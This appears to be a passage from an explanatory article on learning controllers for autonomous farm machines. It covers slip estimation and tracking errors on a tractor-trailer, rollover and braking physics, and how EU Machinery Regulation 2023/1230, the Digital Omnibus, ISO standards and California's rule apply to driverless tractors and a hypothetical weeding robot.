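A model predictive controller, the same kind of planner as on the ETH Zurich racing car, then used the latest coefficients to plan three seconds ahead. It limited the front wheels to 35 degrees either way and the trailer joint to 25, and replanned every 0.2 seconds. Estimating and planning together took at most about 13 milliseconds.

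### Tracking errors on a figure of eight

The tractor drove a figure of eight at 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h) across a field with bumps and holes. It stayed on course even though 11 of the 871 satellite measurements were missing.

In a second experiment, Kayacan, Kayacan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Tube-based Decentralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Autonomous Tractor-Trailer System*, gave the tractor and the trailer separate planners. Each planner ignored the other vehicle's effect, and a fixed correction dealt with the difference between the planned and the actual heading:

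u = ū + K(x − x̄)

The planned command is ū, the planned motion is x̄, and K is a gain that engineers set beforehand. The planner has to leave some of the steering range free for this correction. In this experiment, its limits were 30 degrees for the front wheels and 20 degrees for the trailer. The table gives the mean distance from the path in both experiments.

| Part of the path | Planner | Tractor | Trailer |
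|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Shared | 6.4 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Straight | Separate | 8.0 cm | 5.4 cm |
| Curve, 10 m radius | Shared | 49.8 cm | 41.5 cm |
| Curve, 10 m radius | Separate | 59.5 cm | 55.5 cm |
| Curve, 8 m radius | Separate | 66.9 cm | 64.4 cm |
| Curve, 6.7 m radius | Separate | 76.9 cm | 76.4 cm |

The tractor cut corners because the controller always aimed at a point on the path 1.6 metres ahead of the front axle. This caused the large errors on the curves, which had little to do with slip. The trailer could correct very little of the error because its drawbar was only 20 centimetres long and could move it sideways by at most 10.5 centimetres.

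On the straights, the errors are small enough for some field work but not all. With a mean error of 6.4 centimetres, a hoe that has to pass 5 centimetres from a row of seedlings would often hit them. The experiments don't show how much the learning helped, because the researchers did not repeat the runs with fixed coefficients. *Distributed nonlinear model predictive control of an autonomous tractor-trailer system* (Kayacan, Kayacan and colleagues, 2014) combines the same kind of estimation with another arrangement of the planners.

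The coefficients reflected slip as well as errors in the model, which leaves out the forces on the vehicle. Kayacan and colleagues attribute most of the coefficients' variation in the second experiment to these errors. This hardly matters for steering, because a coefficient can still put the tractor in the right place when it corrects for something other than slip. It would matter a great deal if an engineer later treated κ as a measurement of grip and used it to calculate a braking distance.

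Keeping the coefficients in range does not guarantee that the tractor can follow its path. The 10-metre curve needs an effective steering angle of 8 degrees. If κ falls to 0.25, the front wheels have to turn 32 degrees, which the first controller allowed but the second did not. On the 6.7-metre curve they would have to turn 47 degrees, which neither controller allowed. In the first experiment, the actual wheel angle also exceeded the planned limits by about 1 degree, much as the X-62A briefly exceeded its load limit.

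Driverless machines of about this speed have since reached commercial farms. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that six Thorvald robots, each weighing about 900 pounds, treat 200 acres of vineyard in Mendocino County, California, at night with ultraviolet light, which damages mildew. At another vineyard, the grower used the same model for three seasons before extending its use to more than 600 acres. A person in the field still controls the Mendocino robots, so their record is little evidence of what a machine might do when it learns alone.

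### Soil, slope and load

Adaptive control is useful on farm vehicles because soil, load and slope can change during work. One field can contain dry stubble and wet clay, and a sprayer that empties a 1,000-litre tank becomes about a tonne lighter. On a side slope, a tractor drifts downhill even when its wheels point straight ahead. If its course is 3 degrees below its heading, it moves about 5 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels. A controller that estimates this angle can steer uphill before the error builds up.

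The Leuven model cannot represent that drift, because κ only multiplies the steering angle and has no effect when the angle is zero. The estimator would probably treat the drift as a change in the tractor's heading, which it did not measure directly. It also cannot learn κ on straight rows, because every value of κ predicts the same motion while the front wheels point ahead, a problem called lack of persistent excitation. After 300 metres of straight driving on dry ground, the tractor may begin its turn on a wet headland with an estimate it last updated at the other end of the field.

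A tractor needs less distance to stop at low speed. With a response time of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, it stops within 0.75 metres from 1 metre per second and within 3.75 metres from 3 metres per second. But a worker crouching in tall maize may be hidden until the tractor is a metre away, and a machine weighing several tonnes can crush a person even at walking pace.

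Rollover doesn't require speed at all. A vehicle standing across a slope tips over when

tan(slope) > (half the track width)/(height of the centre of gravity)

A machine with a track of 1.5 metres and a centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the ground tips over on a side slope of 40 degrees. A full tank that raises the centre of gravity to 1.2 metres lowers this limit to 32 degrees, and a 20-centimetre bump under an uphill wheel lowers it by almost 8 degrees more. Small, slow machines also roll over. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected to the European safety standard for ride-on lawnmowers because of overturning, and provided accident data to support its objection.

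Implements add other dangers. The drive shaft behind a tractor commonly turns at 540 revolutions per minute, even when the tractor is stationary, so stopping the wheels is safe only if the implement stops too. A tall sprayer boom can also touch an overhead power line.

### What section 1.2.1 allows a machine to learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Annex III lists the safety requirements for machines, and its section 1.2.1 covers control systems.

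That section requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It also bars the machine and its operators from modifying settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure may increase the risk. Stopping for a person is a safety function, but keeping a hoe in the middle of a row normally is not.

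The wording allows a controller to learn during operation, which EASA's proposal for aircraft prohibits, but whether each change is acceptable depends on what it could lead to. It applies to every control system, whether or not it uses machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that three slip coefficients in a physical model are ordinary adaptive control, but they are still settings that the machine modifies.

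How strict the rule is depends on how "could" is interpreted. Taken literally, the word would bar a change with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, which is stricter than any target in aviation. But the annex also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective completely, the machine must come as close to it as possible. The regulation sets no numerical limit like the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour, so manufacturers and authorities will have to agree on how unlikely a hazard must be before a learned change is acceptable.

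Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy have three further duties:

- They must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- They must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. The data have to be kept for a year, so that authorities can check compliance.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

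The risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on sale, so a manufacturer cannot assess only the parameters the machine has when it leaves the factory. The regulation counts a later change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. This allows manufacturers to assess a range of settings in advance, much as the AI Act does.

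The rule on software records fits learning less well. Manufacturers must log the versions of safety software uploaded after sale and keep the log for five years after each upload. A machine that changes its own parameters uploads nothing, so the log does not cover the change, and the UN regulation on vehicle updates has the same gap. Section 1.1.9 may fill this gap in the machinery rules, because it requires the collection of evidence of changes to the software or its configuration, and a learned parameter is arguably part of the configuration.

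### Outside assessment of safety functions that learn

Most manufacturers can themselves declare that a machine meets the requirements. For six categories listed in Part A of Annex I, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Two of these categories concern learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...", and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

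For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm this reading. A robot that learns to recognise people would need outside assessment of its recognition system but not of its wheels, frame or battery. This keeps the cost down, but hazards can also arise from how the parts work together. A detector that recognises a person early enough for a robot to stop on dry soil may be too slow when the same robot is on wet grass. The manufacturer has to cover such interactions in its own risk assessment.

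A certificate is valid for at most five years. If the safety function keeps learning during that time, the assessment has to cover every setting the function could reach, as with the adaptive autopilot.

### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

Nobody has settled whether a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze counts as self-evolving. The answer matters for a camera system that uses such a network to stop a robot when it detects people. Protective devices of this kind are already in Part B of the annex, so the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has formally recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. If a frozen network counts as self-evolving, the device moves to Part A and a notified body becomes compulsory.

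Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours the broad reading. It describes the regulation as based on capability, so a system trained before sale would still count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour on the basis of that training. Intertek also notes that only a small share of AI applications keep updating their parameters in use. On the narrow reading, then, the two categories would cover very few products. (A testing company also gets more work if the broad reading prevails.)

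The wording favours the narrow reading. It requires the behaviour to evolve, and the annex refers elsewhere to a learning phase and to an "intended evolution" after sale. A frozen network reacts differently to different images, but that is not evolution, since any sensor with a threshold also reacts differently to different inputs. The purpose of Part A supports a broader reading. A category can be placed there because the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain, or because harmonised standards are lacking. Both grounds apply to a frozen network, whose weights nobody can trace to requirements.

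In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), sent in September 2025, several industry associations asked for the outside assessment to be delayed until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide had settled what the text means. They pointed out that a product's category can affect the whole architecture of its control system. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay because it considered the text clear enough already. It warned that the guide was late, so a delay tied to it could last indefinitely, and said that notified bodies could be accredited without harmonised standards.

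Farm machinery makers have pressed for a delay to the cybersecurity rules as well. The *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which their association CEMA published in January, asked for them to be postponed until December 2027. In April the European Commission told its expert group that it did not foresee such a delay.

The guide has not yet resolved the dispute. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks its drafting, reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, none of which deals with AI. In October the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions and was still finishing the explanation of autonomous mobile machines. The guide will not be legally binding, so a court could reach a different conclusion. With weeks left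 before the regulation applies, a manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function can avoid the risk by going to a notified body anyway.

### Which law covers a driverless tractor

The Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors that fall under Regulation (EU) No 167/2013, the EU's type-approval law for farm vehicles, but it covers the machinery mounted on them. It also covers combine harvesters, self-propelled sprayers and most small field robots, because they are not legally tractors. A tractor must have a maximum design speed of at least 6 km/h, so a robot that can't go faster than 5 km/h counts as machinery even if it pulls a hoe.

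A driverless tractor with a self-adjusting hoe is subject to two laws. The Machinery Regulation limits what the hoe may learn. The tractor's steering comes under Regulation 167/2013, whose detailed requirements are mostly written for a driver with a seat, a field of view and controls within reach. That regulation has no clause on a learning phase. A manufacturer whose new technology does not fit the detailed rules can apply for an exemption by showing that the tractor is at least as safe, but the exemption applies to individual tractor types and does not set general rules for driverless ones.

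The AI Act may eventually add some, because it requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in tractors, as it must for aircraft. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that duty has applied since 27 July 2026.

Under this split, two vehicles could weigh the same and use the same slip estimator, yet only the slower one would have to meet the clause on learning. A manufacturer of driverless tractors could sensibly follow section 1.2.1 voluntarily, since the hazards are the same.

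### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Without Regulation 2026/1744, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a machine with a high-risk AI system would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's list that contains cars, tractors and aircraft, where the Act mostly works through each sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that only the few provisions named in the Act's Article 2(2) still apply to machinery directly.

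The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the EU recognises suitable standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

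For about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, section 1.2.1 and the rest of the current annex will therefore be the main European rules on learning machines. The notified bodies' guidance also needs revising, because one of their sheets, approved in 2025, bases their role in checking AI systems on an article of the AI Act that no longer applies to machinery in the same way.

The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety function. An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not qualify, so a slip estimator that keeps a hoe on its row would fall outside the definition. The classification depends heavily on the provider's stated intention, even though an error in an estimator sold for accuracy can still send a robot into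 a ditch. But the general rule in section 1.2.1 does not depend on this definition, so it would still apply to the estimator.

In aviation, the Omnibus made a smaller change, extending the duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation.

### ISO 18497 and ISO 25119

Two international standards give engineers more detail than the law does. ISO 18497 covers automated farm machines. In 2024 ISO replaced its 2018 version with four parts, on design principles, protection against obstacles, the zones in which autonomous machines operate, and verification. ISO 25119 covers the safety-related controls of tractors and farm machinery in general. Its 2018 edition grades control functions from a to e, with e the most demanding, using much the same method as the ASIL grades for cars.

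A robot's person-detection function gets a high grade because a failure could be fatal, and a bystander who hasn't noticed the robot may not step aside. The row-following function gets a low grade as long as a separate system keeps the robot inside the field. If the same software detected people and followed rows, the row-following code would need the higher grade too.

Meeting these standards may not satisfy the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has had around 670 standards checked against the new law and will recognise some of them only with restrictions, particularly where requirements on AI are new. A farm machine could fully meet a recognised standard and still need separate evidence that its learning is safe.

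### California's rule on driverless tractors

California workplace law restricts driverless tractors whether or not their controllers learn. A rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" when it moves under its own power. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was a response to rollovers and to workers jumping off moving machines. The operator may stand elsewhere on the machine under certain conditions, including a top speed of 2 miles an hour, which is slightly below the Leuven tractor's 2.2.

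Growers and manufacturers have tried to change the rule since 2019. In 2022 the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a second petition, from the tractor maker Monarch, after the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, advised that the rule clearly covered self-driving tractors. The board wanted to see the results of Monarch's trial under a temporary exemption. In 2024 Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles, as Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports, and the board set up an advisory committee. Cal/OSHA also clarified that driverless machines may work where no employees are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields.

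At the end of August 2026 the rule was unchanged. The Mendocino Voice found that the committee had last met a year earlier and that the board had not given formal notice of a new rule. Monarch had laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, said unions were asking for data from Californian farms that the law prevented anyone from collecting. Learning in aircraft faces the same difficulty, because EASA wants experience that its own proposal would prevent. Tests in empty fields can provide some of the data, such as how often a machine leaves its path, loses its position or fails to stop for a dummy, but they cannot show how real workers behave around it.

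### A weeding robot that learns its slip

Suppose a company builds an 800-kilogram weeding robot with a top speed of 5 km/h. It is too slow to count as a tractor, so the Machinery Regulation applies. The robot works at 1 metre per second and estimates μ and κ in the same way as the Leuven tractor. A camera system with frozen parameters stops the robot when it detects people. The table shows how section 1.2.1 might apply.

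| Setting | May the robot change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slip coefficients for planning the path | Yes, from 0.25 to 1 and at a limited rate | Safe if engineers have tested the whole range |
| Sideways position of the hoe | Yes, within its guard | The blades stay out of reach |
| Working speed | Only below the set maximum | A higher speed lengthens the stopping distance |
| Steepest permitted slope | Only downwards | A steeper slope could cause a rollover |
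| Distance at which it stops for a person | Only upwards | The distance is a limit of a safety function |
| Edge of the working area | No | The edge defines the robot's movement space |
| The limits in this table | No | The manufacturer sets them in the risk assessment |

The company can test the two slip coefficients thoroughly. Each has 16 possible values in steps of 0.05, which makes 256 pairs. Testing every pair at five speeds, nine slopes and four loads would take 46,080 simulations, or about 13 hours at one second each. The company would also need to simulate changes in the coefficients during a turn and run some tests in real mud.

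Even changes that make the robot more cautious can cause trouble. If it learns to stop 10 metres short of anything that resembles a person, it may halt for every tall weed, and the farmer may cover the camera to keep it moving. The stopping distance should therefore have an upper limit too.

A value of μ that is harmless in the middle of the field can be dangerous at its edge. If the robot has learned on wet soil that μ is 0.7 and then reaches a dry strip beside a ditch, where μ is close to 1, its three-second plan will predict 2.1 metres of travel, but the robot will move about 3 metres. Until the estimate is corrected, the planner could start the turn up to 90 centimetres too late. Changing μ could then lead to a hazardous situation, which the regulation forbids.

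The company can solve this with a separate monitor that stops the robot before the edge without using μ. The monitor takes the robot's position and speed from the satellite receiver. With one missing measurement and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the robot travels up to 70 centimetres before the brakes act. It needs another 50 centimetres to stop at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, so the monitor has to act at least 1.2 metres from the edge. On a wet downhill slope where the brakes manage only half that deceleration, the distance is 1.7 metres, and the monitor should always assume this worse case. Wheel sensors would be a poor substitute for the receiver because they report a speed of zero if the wheels lock and the robot slides.

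A strip 1.7 metres wide around a large field contains a lot of weeds, so the company may want to let the robot shorten that margin on dry soil. A learned estimate of braking distance would then be part of a safety function. If the estimate uses machine learning, the system falls into Part A on either reading of "self-evolving", and the company needs a notified body to assess it. Keeping the learned coefficients out of the monitor avoids that assessment but leaves some ground unweeded, and the frozen camera system may need an assessment anyway.

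The same clause allows deliberate tests of slip. A long straight row leaves κ uncertain, so the robot could steer a few degrees left and right before a turn to update it. In the open part of the field, with the hoe raised and nobody near, this could at worst flatten a few plants. Beside the ditch or across a steep slope, it could lead to a hazardous situation, so the software must block the test there.

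The duties to keep records and allow correction are comparatively easy to meet. If the robot records 100 bytes about its safety decisions and slip coefficients five times a second, ten hours a day, 200 days a year, it stores 3.6 gigabytes a year. For correction, the farmer needs a stop control that works from outside the danger zone and a way to restore the factory coefficients. The robot should stand still during a reset, because a jump in κ from 0.5 to 1 would halve the steering angle mid-turn.
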